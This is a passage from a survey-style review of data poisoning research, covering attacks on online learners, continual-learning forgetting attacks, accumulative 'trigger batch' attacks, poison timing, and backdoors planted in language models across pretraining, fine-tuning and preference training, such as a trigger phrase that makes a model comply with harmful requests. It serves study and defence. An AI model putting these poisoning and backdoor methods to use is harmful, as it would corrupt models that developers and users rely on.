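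Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, described hostile poisoning in these terms. Their poisoner intercepts training examples one at a time. The *state* is the current model $\theta_t$ together with the clean example $z_t$ that has just arrived. The *action* is the altered example $a_t$ that the poisoner passes on. The trainer's update rule $f$ then gives the next model, $\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$. Each step has a cost:

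$$g(\theta_t, z_t, a_t) = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$$

The first term measures how far the model is from what the poisoner wants, for example its distance from a target model. The second measures the size of the alteration, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The poisoner looks for a *policy* (a rule that gives an action for every state) that minimizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t g$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

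The poisoner knows the update rule, the starting model and all the data so far, but not what will arrive next. Zhang and colleagues therefore use *model predictive control*. The poisoner estimates the data distribution from the examples it has seen, samples a possible sequence of future examples, and plans its alterations for a fixed number of steps ahead. It makes only the first alteration, then plans again when the next example arrives. Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the poisoner learns a policy in simulation before the attack and uses it unchanged during the attack.

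In a small test, the trainer's model had two cluster centres on a line. Clean data would have drawn them to −1 and +1, but the poisoner wanted them at −3 and +3. The poisoner tried to minimise an objective summed over 500 steps. The total was 3,643 if it did nothing and 3,372 if it considered only the current step. Planning 100 steps ahead reduced the total to 1,265, and full knowledge of the future data reduced it to 1,256.

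A greedy poisoner, which minimises its objective for the current step only, fails here because one example moves a centre by at most 1% of the distance between the example and the centre. It makes alterations of no more than about a tenth of the centre's remaining distance to its target, which barely moves the model. But the effect of an alteration also fades slowly. With the discount of 0.99 used in the test, the effect summed over all later steps is about fifty times the effect on the first. The planning poisoner took this into account by making large alterations early. Once the centres were near their targets, it needed only small ones to keep them there.

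The same pattern appeared on ten real data streams of 300 steps each. Greedy poisoning was only slightly better than doing nothing. Planning matched the all-knowing poisoner on the seven streams where it could look 80 steps ahead. On the other three, limited computing time restricted it to 20 steps, and reinforcement learning did better than planning. All these figures combine the distance from a target with the size of the alterations, so they don't measure how much accuracy the trainer lost.

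Zhang and colleagues also prove that having to estimate the distribution raises the poisoner's total cost by at most $\gamma C_{\max}\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step and $\varepsilon$ is the total difference between the estimated and true distributions. The total cost can't exceed $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. The experiments are better evidence that a poisoner can manage with an estimate.

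Knowing the order of the data also helps the attacker. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, found that attacks designed for data arriving in sequence did significantly better than attacks that ignored the sequence, although the researchers assumed the attacker knew the future stream.

A protective publisher is in a weaker position than any of these poisoners because it sees neither the trainer's model nor the update rule. It would have to update a surrogate model after every release and use it to plan the next one. If the trainer also uses other data, the surrogate may drift further from the real model with each update.

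### A linear model under continuous attack

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, found exact answers for a simpler version of the control problem. Their poisoner changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. They use a *teacher-student* set-up, in which one model (the teacher) supplies the correct labels and another with the same structure (the student) learns from them. The student stands for the trainer's model, and the teacher tells the researchers exactly what it should have learned. The poisoner has a target model of its own. In the theoretical part, all three are linear. With $D$ inputs $x$ and parameters $w$, the output is

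$$\phi(x;w) = \frac{w^{\mathsf T}x}{\sqrt{D}}$$

For each batch, the poisoner chooses a number $a$ and mixes the clean label $y$ with the target's label $y^*$:

$$y^\dagger = (1-a)\,y + a\,y^*$$

The label is unchanged at $a=0$ and equals the target's label at $a=1$. The student first learns from clean data until it matches the teacher. The attack then begins, and the student makes one gradient update per batch, using each batch only once.

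Let $d$ be the student's distance from the teacher as a fraction of the target's distance from the teacher. A student that agrees with the teacher has $d=0$, and one that agrees with the target has $d=1$. If the batches are very large and the poisoner always uses the same $a$, the student ends up at $d=a$, just as the single parameter settled at the mean of the batches. Apart from a constant factor, the poisoner's cost per step in this *steady state* is

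$$(1-d)^2 + C a^2$$

where $C$ is the price of altering labels and $1/C$ is the strength of the attack. Substituting $d=a$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = d = \frac{1}{C+1}$$

Margiotta and colleagues derive this result with control theory, assuming that the long run dominates the total cost. The poisoner moves the student a quarter of the way to the target when $C=3$, half of the way when $C=1$, and three quarters of the way when $C=1/3$.

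### The threshold at which accuracy collapses

Suppose the sign of the output decides between two classes, and the poisoner wants to reverse every answer. The target's parameters are then the teacher's with the opposite sign, and the student's are $(1-2d)$ times the teacher's. As long as $d$ is below one half, this factor is positive and the student classifies every input correctly, even at $d=0.49$, where its outputs have shrunk to 2% of their original size. As soon as $d$ exceeds one half, the factor becomes negative and every answer is wrong.

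Since $d$ equals one half when $C=1$, accuracy drops from 100% to 0% as the strength of the attack passes 1. The paper's formula for accuracy mistakenly reverses this, giving full accuracy where labels are easy to alter. The equation for $d$ and the experiments both show the opposite.

The sign of the labels helps explain the collapse. When $a$ is above one half, every poisoned label has the wrong sign, so the student learns only from reversed labels and gets everything wrong. Accuracy gives the trainer no warning before then, but the student's mean squared error on clean labels does, because it grows steadily in proportion to $d^2$.

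A poisoner who reaches only a share $\rho$ of each batch has less effect. For large batches, Margiotta and colleagues find

$$d = \frac{1}{C/\rho + 1}$$

The cost of altering labels is now in effect multiplied by $1/\rho$, and accuracy collapses at $C=\rho$, where the poisoner has to use $a = 1/(2\rho)$. A poisoner that controls half of the batch ($\rho = 1/2$) must reverse its labels completely ($a = 1$). One that controls a quarter needs $a = 2$, which turns a label of 1 into −3. If the trainer accepted only valid labels, a poisoner with less than half of every large batch could never push accuracy past the threshold in this linear model. Margiotta and colleagues don't discuss this limit, and their simulations of partly poisoned batches allowed $a$ to go up to 3.

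### Why small batches help a greedy poisoner

With small batches, the data vary at random from one update to the next, and the control problem has no simple exact solution. Margiotta and colleagues therefore analyse a greedy poisoner, which minimises the penalty for the current alteration plus the weighted damage after the next update. The weight stands in for everything that happens later. In their linear simulations, each update closes 2% of the gap on average, and the weight is 50. With one example per batch, this poisoner made almost the same choices as one who knew the whole future stream. The greedy poisoner that did so badly in 2019 had no such weight, which probably explains why greedy poisoning was almost useless in that study but nearly optimal in this one.

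Their most unexpected result is that this poisoner does better when batches are small. The reason is that some examples move the student more than others. Let $s$ be the average influence of the examples in a batch, scaled so that its mean over many batches is 1. When the student is near its resting point, the greedy poisoner uses approximately

$$a = \frac{(1-d)\,s}{C}$$

so it alters labels most where they have the most effect. The student rests where the average pull of the poisoned labels, which is the mean of $s \times a$, equals $d$. For normally distributed inputs and $P$ examples per batch, the mean of $s^2$ is $1+2/P$. This gives

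$$d = \frac{1-d}{C}\left(1+\frac{2}{P}\right), \quad\text{or}\quad d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C+1}$$

The table shows the result for $C=1$.

| Examples per update | Average change to the labels, $a$ | How far the student moves, $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When each update uses a single example, the poisoner changes the labels by a quarter on average and moves the student three quarters of the way to the target. In large batches, influential and uninfluential examples average out, so the batches are all similar and the poisoner has no differences to exploit. The average student passes the halfway point at $C=3$ with one example per update and at $C=1.2$ with ten. Accuracy then falls gradually because a student trained on small batches fluctuates from update to update.

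Larger batches hinder the poisoner only because it must use the same $a$ for every label in a batch. When Margiotta and colleagues let it choose a separate value for each label, $d$ became $1/(C/3+1)$ for every batch size, the same as for single examples. The only obstacle to doing this is the extra computation, so a trainer can't rely on larger batches for protection.

This theory also has little bearing on the size of releases. Its batches are mini-batches, each containing the data for one gradient update, and the poisoner sees the model just before that update. However, someone who poisons a release of 5,000 pictures has to finish before training starts, without knowing which pictures will share a mini-batch or what the model will look like when it trains on them.

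### Tests on real pictures

Margiotta and colleagues tested greedy attacks on two tasks: classifying handwritten digits as ones or sevens, and classifying CIFAR-10 images as cats or dogs. For the digits, a logistic regression model and LeNet, a small convolutional network, updated all their parameters during the attack. For the animals, VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger networks pretrained on ImageNet, updated only their last layer. The poisoner could not go beyond the target's labels, so $a$ stayed between 0 and 1.

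In all four cases, accuracy collapsed once the attack passed a critical strength, and smaller batches let the poisoner move the model further. The distances roughly followed the linear formula. For the two pretrained networks, the distances stayed above 0 under very weak attacks and below 1 under very strong ones, because training also used *weight decay*, which continually shrinks the parameters. The LeNet results come from single runs because calibrating the greedy weight took too long to repeat.

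The tests therefore support the general shape of the theory for two-class problems in which a poisoner sees the model and can alter every label. The clean labels came from a trained network with the same architecture, not from people, and the trainer had no defences. The data source also did not change, whereas trainers often update their models because the data change. Protective publishers usually leave labels correct, so these results are mainly a warning to trainers who collect labels from users.

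### Updates that erase earlier tasks

When new releases contain different material from old ones, a model may lose what it learned before, even if nobody has poisoned the data. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and methods for avoiding it are called *continual learning*. Some penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, and others use replay. A poisoner can try to make the forgetting worse, which harms abilities the model learned from clean data.

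Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) attacked five methods of the first kind in *BrainWash*. In one test they divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each and poisoned only the tenth task's pictures. Their poisoner has the trainer's current model and the data for the coming task, but no data from earlier tasks, so it reconstructs rough substitutes for the old pictures from the model. It then alters the new pictures so that training on them raises the model's loss on the substitutes. A "reckless" poisoner tries only to make the model forget earlier tasks, while a "cautious" one also tries to keep accuracy on the new task high, in case the trainer checks it.

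The table gives results for elastic weight consolidation, one of the best-known methods. The change on earlier tasks is each task's accuracy after the tenth update minus its accuracy just after the model learned it, averaged across those tasks.

| Pictures in the tenth task | Change on earlier tasks, bound 0.1 | Change on earlier tasks, bound 0.3 | Accuracy on tenth task, bound 0.1 | Accuracy on tenth task, bound 0.3 |
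|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.2 | −5.2 | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Random noise | −5.1 | −12.2 | 67.0% | 57.5% |
| Cautious poison | −9.5 | −24.7 | 58.8% | 42.2% |
| Reckless poison | −12.6 | −29.1 | 51.0% | 25.5% |

A single poisoned release thus lowered accuracy by up to 29 points on tasks the model had learned from clean data, compared with 5 points for a clean release. But under the larger bound, each pixel can change by 30% of its range, or about 77/255, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. Random noise of that size also did considerable damage, and with another method, Riemannian Walk, it caused more forgetting than the reckless poison (25.5 points against 21.6). The cautious poison was not very well hidden either, since accuracy on the new task fell by 26 points at the larger bound.

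The poisoner did about as well without the original pictures from earlier tasks. Forgetting was about 28 points when it used those pictures and 29 when it used reconstructed ones. A longer clean history also helped the trainer less than it would under retraining from scratch. Abbasi and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into twenty smaller tasks and poisoned the tenth, fifteenth or twentieth. Poisoning the twentieth task instead of the tenth cut the poisoned share of all the data so far from 10% to 5%, but reduced forgetting only from 17.5 to 14.0 points. With clean data, forgetting was about 2 points or less.

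### Making a model forget one chosen task

*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) targeted a single earlier task and poisoned a much smaller share of the later data. The simplest such attack inserts mislabelled examples from the old task into a later release. PACOL instead alters correctly labelled pictures from the new task until their gradient resembles the one the mislabelled examples would produce. This method is close to the gradient alignment that Fowl and colleagues used for protection.

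In the main tests, the trainer used *generative replay*, in which a second network produces imitations of old examples and the trainer mixes them into each update. The model learned five tasks in a row, and the poisoner tried to make it forget the first by poisoning 3% of the data for the fourth and fifth. The table shows accuracy on the first task after all five. The PACOL column gives the results for a poisoner with access to the model.

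| Sequence of tasks | No poison | PACOL, 3% | Wrong labels, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits at five rotations | 93.3% | 84.7% | 22.4% |
| Handwritten digits, two new ones per task | 87.1% | 68.0% | 8.9% |
| House numbers, two new digits per task | 71.0% | 65.0% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two new classes per task | 78.3% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

Wrong labels reduced accuracy far more than PACOL did in the three sequences of digit images. With 5% poison, accuracy in the second row fell to 4.3% with wrong labels and 65.7% with PACOL. Wrong labels are also much easier to detect. On raw digit images, one distance-based filter caught between 59% and 98% of the mislabelled examples, depending on its budget, but never more than 8% of PACOL's. On CIFAR-10, neither attack reduced accuracy much, so the large drops may not carry over to more complicated images.

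Accuracy on the other tasks mostly stayed close to its usual level. A trainer who tests each updated model only on the newest data could therefore miss the drop in accuracy.

PACOL did not need access to the trainer's model. In the second row of the table, a poisoner who knew neither the model's parameters nor its architecture reduced accuracy to 65.5%, slightly lower than one who knew both. The poisoner without this knowledge used a surrogate model trained on other examples of the first task. A protective publisher could be in a good position to copy this approach, because it can train a surrogate on its own earlier releases. If the trainer notices the drop in accuracy, though, it can go back to its previous model.

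### Poison that blocks later learning

Forgetting attacks damage what a model has already learned. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) instead tried to stop a model from learning a new class, either in the poisoned release or in the clean one after it. They tested this on three methods that learn one class per step: iCaRL and ER-ACE, which store some old examples, and DER, which adds a new set of feature-extracting layers at every step and freezes the old ones.

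In the simplest attack tested, the poisoner gives one class the label of a class that has not arrived yet. For example, the model is trained on pictures of twos labeled "9", so it already associates that label with twos when the real nines arrive. This lowered accuracy on the later class for every pair of digits tried, by up to 62 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the largest reduction was about 40%, with DER. The later release contained no poisoned data, so a trainer who inspected only that release would find nothing wrong.

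The attack requires the poisoner to mislabel an entire release, which a person would notice by looking at a few pictures. Kluss and Bunzel also tried slightly perturbing the pictures while keeping their labels correct. When they perturbed the pictures of the class they wanted to block, accuracy on that class fell to nearly zero, even for DER, which reached over 80% on clean pictures. This is consistent with the earlier results on classes for which the trainer has no clean examples.

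Perturbing one release to block learning from the next worked much less reliably. One version reduced accuracy on the following class by up to 10% in some cases and raised it in others. Another left DER's accuracy about the same as without poison and improved iCaRL's in five of eight cases. Kluss and Bunzel conclude that an attacker can degrade later steps by manipulating a single one, but their strong evidence for this comes from wrong labels and swapped pictures. A publisher who wants its pictures to look normal can't yet rely on poisoning one release to impair what a model learns from the next.

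## When in the sequence poison does most damage

An outsider can rarely poison every release. It may have only a limited number of accounts or uploads, so it has to choose which releases to use them on. The best choice depends on how the trainer retrains and which models the poisoner wants to spoil. If the trainer updates its model for a year and sells only the last version, the earlier versions don't matter. If it deploys a new model each month, every one of them can make serious mistakes.

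The one-parameter example shows roughly how large the difference is. Suppose the trainer already has five clean releases and ten more will arrive. The poisoner can poison two of those ten, shifting the mean of each by 1. The update rules are the same as before. The table shows how far the poison moves the parameter from its clean value.

| Poisoned releases | Incremental, last model | Incremental, average of ten models | From scratch, last model | From scratch, average of ten models |
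|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two of ten | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Last two of ten | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When the trainer updates the model incrementally, late poison does six times as much damage to the last model as early poison, because recent batches weigh most. Across all ten models, early poison does three times as much damage as late poison, because it affects more of them. When the trainer retrains from scratch, timing makes no difference to the last model, but early poison does about nine times as much damage on average across the ten.

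If a trainer keeps only the last four releases, poison from earlier releases can't affect the last model. Averaged over all the models, every position with at least three releases after it is equally good for the poisoner.

Waiting until the last release to poison the data helps the poisoner only when the last model is the one that matters and the trainer gives recent data more weight. The poisoner also has to know which release will be the last.

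### Three schedules for a stream of 400 examples

Wang and Chaudhuri tested this choice in 2018 in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*. Their trainer has a linear classifier with parameters $w$ and updates it after every single example. Let $f(w)$ be the classifier's error rate, $w_t$ its parameters after $t$ examples and $T$ the length of the stream. In the *semi-online* setting, the poisoner wants to maximise the error of the last classifier, $f(w_T)$. In the *fully-online* setting, it wants to maximise the total over all of them:

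$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$$

The poisoner may change at most $K$ examples, in any way that keeps each feature between −1 and 1. To find good changes, it traces the effect of an example forward through every later update. That is impractical for a deep network but cheap for a small linear model. The number of ways to choose $K$ positions out of $T$ is still far too large to search, so Wang and Chaudhuri compared three schedules:

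- *Incremental*: the poisoner repeatedly finds the example whose alteration would do most damage and changes it a little, until it has touched $K$ different examples.
- *Interval*: it changes $K$ consecutive examples, after trying different places in the stream for the block.
- *Teach-and-reinforce*: it spends a share $\alpha$ of its budget on the very first examples and spaces the rest evenly over the remaining stream. With $T=400$, $K=40$ and $\alpha=0.25$, it changes the first 10 examples and then every thirteenth one.

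They ran the schedules on four two-class tasks: synthetic points in two clusters, handwritten 1s against 7s, pictures of sandals against boots, and spam against ordinary email. Each stream had 400 examples, and the classifier had already been trained on a separate set of 400. Its accuracy stayed above 90% on clean streams.

The incremental and interval schedules did the most damage overall when only the last classifier counted, while teach-and-reinforce did the most when every classifier counted. A single block of poison mainly hurts the classifiers trained soon after it, whereas teach-and-reinforce starts with a burst of poison and regularly adds more, which keeps the error high throughout.

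The trainer's *step size*, which sets how far each example can move the classifier, mattered as much as the poisoner's aim. The table shows where the interval schedule placed its block. The budget was 40 examples for the two image tasks, 80 for spam and 160 for the synthetic points.

| Step size at example $t$ | Only the last classifier counts | Every classifier counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start |
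| Shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ | End | Start |
| Shrinks as $1/t$ | Start | Start |

The incremental schedule mostly put poison in the same places. On the two image tasks, however, it spread the poison over the stream when the attack's objective covered every classifier and the step size was constant or shrank slowly.

The shrinking step size explains the bottom row, which is surprising because you would expect a poisoner who cares only about the last classifier to wait. With a step size of $1/t$, the last of 400 examples moves the classifier only 1/400 as much as the first would have, other things being equal. With $1/\sqrt{t}$, the ratio is 1/20. All three schedules also did more damage under the fastest decay. Poisoning late therefore makes sense against trainers whose updates stay large, but lowering the step size over time makes early data the more attractive target.

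Simple label flipping, even at the best of the three placements tried, was less effective than the best of the three schedules. All these results come from small linear models and a poisoner who knew the whole stream in advance, although Zhang and colleagues showed that near-optimal attacks are possible without that knowledge. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) did not use the existing fully-online methods because they either needed the whole clean stream or took too much computation on long streams. Its poisoner looks at the current model whenever the poisoner gets a turn and pushes that model towards a fixed bad one.

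### An early phase that leaves accuracy alone

The three schedules all treat poison as damage that begins when the poison arrives. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, separated the two. Their poisoner first spends many updates making the model fragile while its accuracy stays about the same. One further batch, the *trigger batch*, then makes the accuracy collapse in a single update. (This trigger is a batch of training data and has nothing to do with the trigger of a backdoor.)

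To see how this works, take one update with step size $\beta$ on a batch $S_T$, which the poisoner may have altered to $\mathcal{P}(S_T)$. The loss on some clean validation data $S_{\text{val}}$ after the update is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T) - \beta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{P}(S_T);\theta_T)$$

The product on the right measures how well the two gradients agree. It is normally positive, since fitting a new batch of pictures also helps with other pictures of the same kind, and the loss goes down. A poisoner wants it to be as negative as possible. An ordinary poisoner can change only the batch, so it changes only the second gradient. But both gradients also depend on the parameters $\theta_T$, and the poisoner can influence those through the earlier batches. Pang and colleagues write $\mathcal{A}(\theta_T)$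 for the parameters that result from poisoning those batches, and give the poisoner this problem:

$$\min_{\mathcal{P},\mathcal{A}} \; \nabla\mathcal{L}(S_{\text{val}};\mathcal{A}(\theta_T))^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{P}(S_T);\mathcal{A}(\theta_T)) \quad \text{where} \quad \mathcal{L}(S_{\text{val}};\mathcal{A}(\theta_T)) \le \mathcal{L}(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T)+\gamma$$

The poisoner looks for parameters at which the model still performs almost normally, but learning from the trigger batch would most harm its performance on everything else. The tolerance $\gamma$ is how much worse the model may perform before the trigger.

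At each step of the early phase, the poisoner alters the current batch so that its gradient aligns with the sum of two directions. One is the gradient of the clean batch, which keeps the model learning its task. The other is the direction that makes the trigger batch more harmful, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. To do this, the poisoner needs the model's parameters at every step, some validation data and the batch that will later serve as the trigger.

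### How far accuracy falls with and without the early phase

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 pictures for 40 passes in mini-batches of 100, and then let the poisoner alter the pictures in the following mini-batches. They stopped the early phase if accuracy left a set range, for example by dropping below 80%. The table gives accuracy just before and after the single update on the trigger batch.

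| Trigger batch | Without the early phase | With the early phase |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.38% → 84.07% | 80.90% → 76.94% |
| Poisoned, bound 8/255 | 83.38% → 82.11% | 81.31% → 76.05% |
| Poisoned, bound 16/255 | 83.38% → 80.85% | 80.02% → 71.10% |
| Poisoned, bound about 26/255 | 83.38% → 80.52% | 81.16% → 70.13% |

In the first row, an ordinary clean batch lowers accuracy by 4 points after the early phase, although it would otherwise have raised it slightly. With poisoned triggers, the early phase makes the one-step drop about four times as large. In a related test, poisoning only 10% of each batch still caused a 6-point drop, compared with 12 points when every picture was poisoned.

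Pang and colleagues also report somewhat larger drops in runs where they raised the optimizer's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1 during the early phase. The trainer sets the momentum, so someone who controls only the data could not change it.

The much larger drop in the paper's introduction, from 82.09% to 27.66%, comes from a simulation of *federated learning*. In this setup, many devices compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server, so a poisoner who controls devices can send false gradients without finding pictures that produce them. The server *clips* the gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length. With that length set to 10, the strongest single poisoned update lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 70.16%. After an early phase of 1,000 updates, which lowered accuracy by little more than a point, one clean batch was enough to bring it down to 27.66%.

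Clipping makes the early phase worthwhile for the poisoner in this setting. Without it, a single poisoned gradient could reduce the model's accuracy to 10.18%, about what guessing would achieve, and the poisoner would not need to prepare. The results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, follow the same pattern. There, the model starts at about 98% accuracy, the early phase lasts 200 updates, and clipping limits each entry of the gradient.

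| Clipping limit | One poisoned update | Early phase, then the trigger batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.93% | 22.49% |
| 10 | 89.24% | 22.49% |
| 1 | 98.12% | 32.87% |
| 0.1 | 98.28% | 51.28% |

Clipping easily shrinks a large harmful update, but it doesn't stop many small ones that each stay under the limit and add up. Very tight clipping slows the model's learning from clean data as well as from poisoned data.

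The trigger does more damage after a longer early phase. In another CIFAR-10 test, a clean trigger batch did no damage after 50 preparatory updates, leaving accuracy at 84%, but it reduced accuracy to 63% after 200 updates and 42% after 500. When the trigger was also poisoned, 200 updates were enough to reduce accuracy to 34%. Training longer on clean data beforehand gave little protection. When the model had made 100 clean passes over the data instead of 40, the early phase and trigger still reduced accuracy to about 25%.

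### Why watching accuracy misses the first phase

The early phase changes how the model's answers will move at the next update, which neither accuracy nor any other test of its current answers measures. The poisoner's problem also includes the monitor's tolerance, as $\gamma$. A trainer who sees accuracy fall from 83.4% to 82.1% over 1,000 updates on live data would probably attribute it to ordinary variation.

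By the time the monitor shows a real drop in accuracy, the harmful update has already happened. The trainer can restore a saved copy of the model, but the copy saved just before the collapse is already fragile. The trainer would need a copy from before the early phase, and the accuracy record gives little hint of when that phase began.

The attack works only under narrow conditions, however. It depends on the order of the batches, so retraining from scratch on shuffled data would defeat it. A trainer who updates incrementally but shuffles each release is also a poor target, because the poisoner can't choose which pictures form the trigger batch. Pang and colleagues measured accuracy straight after the trigger, so their figures don't show how quickly later clean batches would repair the model. The realistic targets are services that learn continuously from live data and share their parameters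 with many devices, rather than a competitor who scrapes a platform once a month.

### One budget split between two stages of training

A version of the placement problem also arises with language models. Developers first *pretrain* a model on a large body of text, then train it in further stages, each with its own data. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns from example answers. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Developers can train the model on these pairs directly, with a method called DPO, or first train a separate *reward model* to score answers and then use PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to raise the language model's scores.

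*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how poison in one training stage interacts with poison in the next. The stages differ in both training method and kind of data, so the results don't directly apply to repeated releases of the same kind of data. The paper does test whether a poisoner should concentrate its budget in one stage or divide it across stages.

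The poison plants a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse. The preference pairs came from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Success is the share of 250 harmful requests, all containing the phrase, that the final model answered.

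Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 examples) during fine-tuning created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A clean second stage, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced its success rate to near zero in all four models. A developer who tested the finished model would conclude that the poison was gone.

For the DPO route, Sanderson and colleagues tried different ways of dividing the poison, using the smallest Qwen model.

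| Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

With a poisoning budget of 1.5%, the backdoor worked on 100% of requests when the poison was split between the stages and on 92.8% when it all went into the second. The backdoor also took hold after fewer training steps with the split. The gap is 18 of the 250 requests, and the researchers don't report repeated training runs, so it may be partly luck. The budgets are also equal only as sums of percentages, since half a per cent is about 22 of the refusal examples but a different number of the preference pairs. If the preference set is larger, the split used fewer poisoned examples, and the result is stronger than it looks.

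In the last row of the table, a total of 2.5% poison, most of it in the first stage, was much less effective than 1.5% in the second stage alone. Sanderson and colleagues call the two contributions additive, but a percentage point of poison clearly had more effect in the later stage than in the earlier one. Poisoning was most effective with a small early dose and a larger late one.

The reward-model route behaved differently. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs achieved almost nothing when fine-tuning had been clean, and poisoned fine-tuning achieved almost nothing when the preference data were clean. Together they largely succeeded in the larger models. For Llama, the answers to prompts with and without the phrase differed clearly only when both stages contained poison. The smallest Qwen model resisted even with 10% of the pairs poisoned. (One chart of success rates for this route carries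 that model's name and nevertheless shows the combined attack working, so its label is probably wrong.)

The researchers infer that clean preference training switches the backdoor off without removing it, and that later poison can switch it on again. This would explain why a tiny first dose is so useful. But when they put a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model, the backdoor mostly did not return. Poison that entered at the DPO stage survived better.

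The two doses also have to work towards the same goal. In a test with two independent poisoners, each using its own phrase, Llama reacted strongly to the phrase from the DPO stage and only weakly to the one from fine-tuning. When a prompt contained both phrases, Llama responded much as it did to the DPO phrase alone. Someone who poisons an early stage therefore can't count on another attacker's later poison to revive the effect.

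Developers who test each data source separately will misjudge the risk of poisoning. For example, a team that poisoned only its reward data as an exercise would see no effect.

### Poison planted long before the end

Sanderson and colleagues' first-stage poison faded under clean training, as the one-parameter example predicts. Other work on language models suggests that early poison can fade slowly, or hardly at all.

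*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the same poison at different points of one pretraining run. The experiment used Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, and a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. The full run of the 6.9-billion-parameter version was 143,000 batches. The researchers continued training from the copies saved at batches 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, using wholly poisoned batches and the same step size each time. After four batches, all three had learned the backdoor well. The amount of earlier clean text made no visible difference.

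Clean text that came after the poison weakened the backdoor, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues poisoned five batches near the end and finished the run on clean data, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took many times more clean training than the last. Late poison is still the most effective in the final model, but earlier poison may be only slightly less so. The clean training that follows earlier poison also made the backdoor less likely to be found by accident. Just after poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger could also make the model switch to German, and clean training soon corrected this while leaving much of the backdoor in place.

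Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch, testing 10%, 25% and 50%. With higher shares, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same success. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates containing poison, so a fixed number of poisoned examples has more effect when spread over more updates. They expect this to matter only when each batch contains a lot of poison, which is unlikely in a realistic attack.

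Poisoners can also optimise a backdoor to survive later clean fine-tuning, as P-Trojan does in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). When the backdoor targeted mathematics problems, it worked as often after the clean stages as before them. The order of those stages didn't matter much either. In one test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the backdoor's success was about the same whether the trainer fine-tuned on clean data from the poisoned task before or after unrelated mathematics and programming tasks.

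The most recent evidence comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then applied clean fine-tuning, clean DPO and clean reinforcement learning. With one of its two poison designs, the backdoor partly survived all three stages in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the 4-billion-parameter model, roughly one test prompt in nine still produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The other design left a much weaker backdoor from the start.

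This doesn't contradict the near-zero results for poisoned fine-tuning, because the pretraining dose was much larger. 0.1% of a pretraining set is far more text than the 90 refusal examples that a clean DPO stage neutralised.

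## Defences for a trainer whose data are poisoned round after round

A defence that stops one poisoned batch may still fail over a year of monthly updates, because the poisoner can learn which examples get through and adjust the next batch, and because damage too small to notice in one update can add up. Researchers designed the defences below for hostile poisoning, in which most of the data are clean. They offer little to a trainer whose data all come from a protective publisher, because a filter would have to reject every picture and every model in a vote would be poisoned.

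### Four filters for a linear model

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, which first appeared in 2019, analyses four filters for a trainer with a logistic regression model. The model's answer is the sign of $\theta^{\mathsf T}x$, and the trainer makes one update after each example. For an input $x$ with label $y$, which is +1 or −1, the update with step size $\eta$ is

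$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{1+\exp(y\,\theta_t^{\mathsf T}x)}\;yx$$

The fraction is always positive, so each example pushes the parameters in the direction $yx$. The poisoner knows the filter's rule and threshold, and looks for examples that pass the filter and push the model towards a target $\theta^*$, such as the correct model's parameters with all their signs reversed.

| Filter | Accepts an example if | Poisoning is rapid when | The target is out of reach when |
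|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Its length is at most $R$ | Always | Never |
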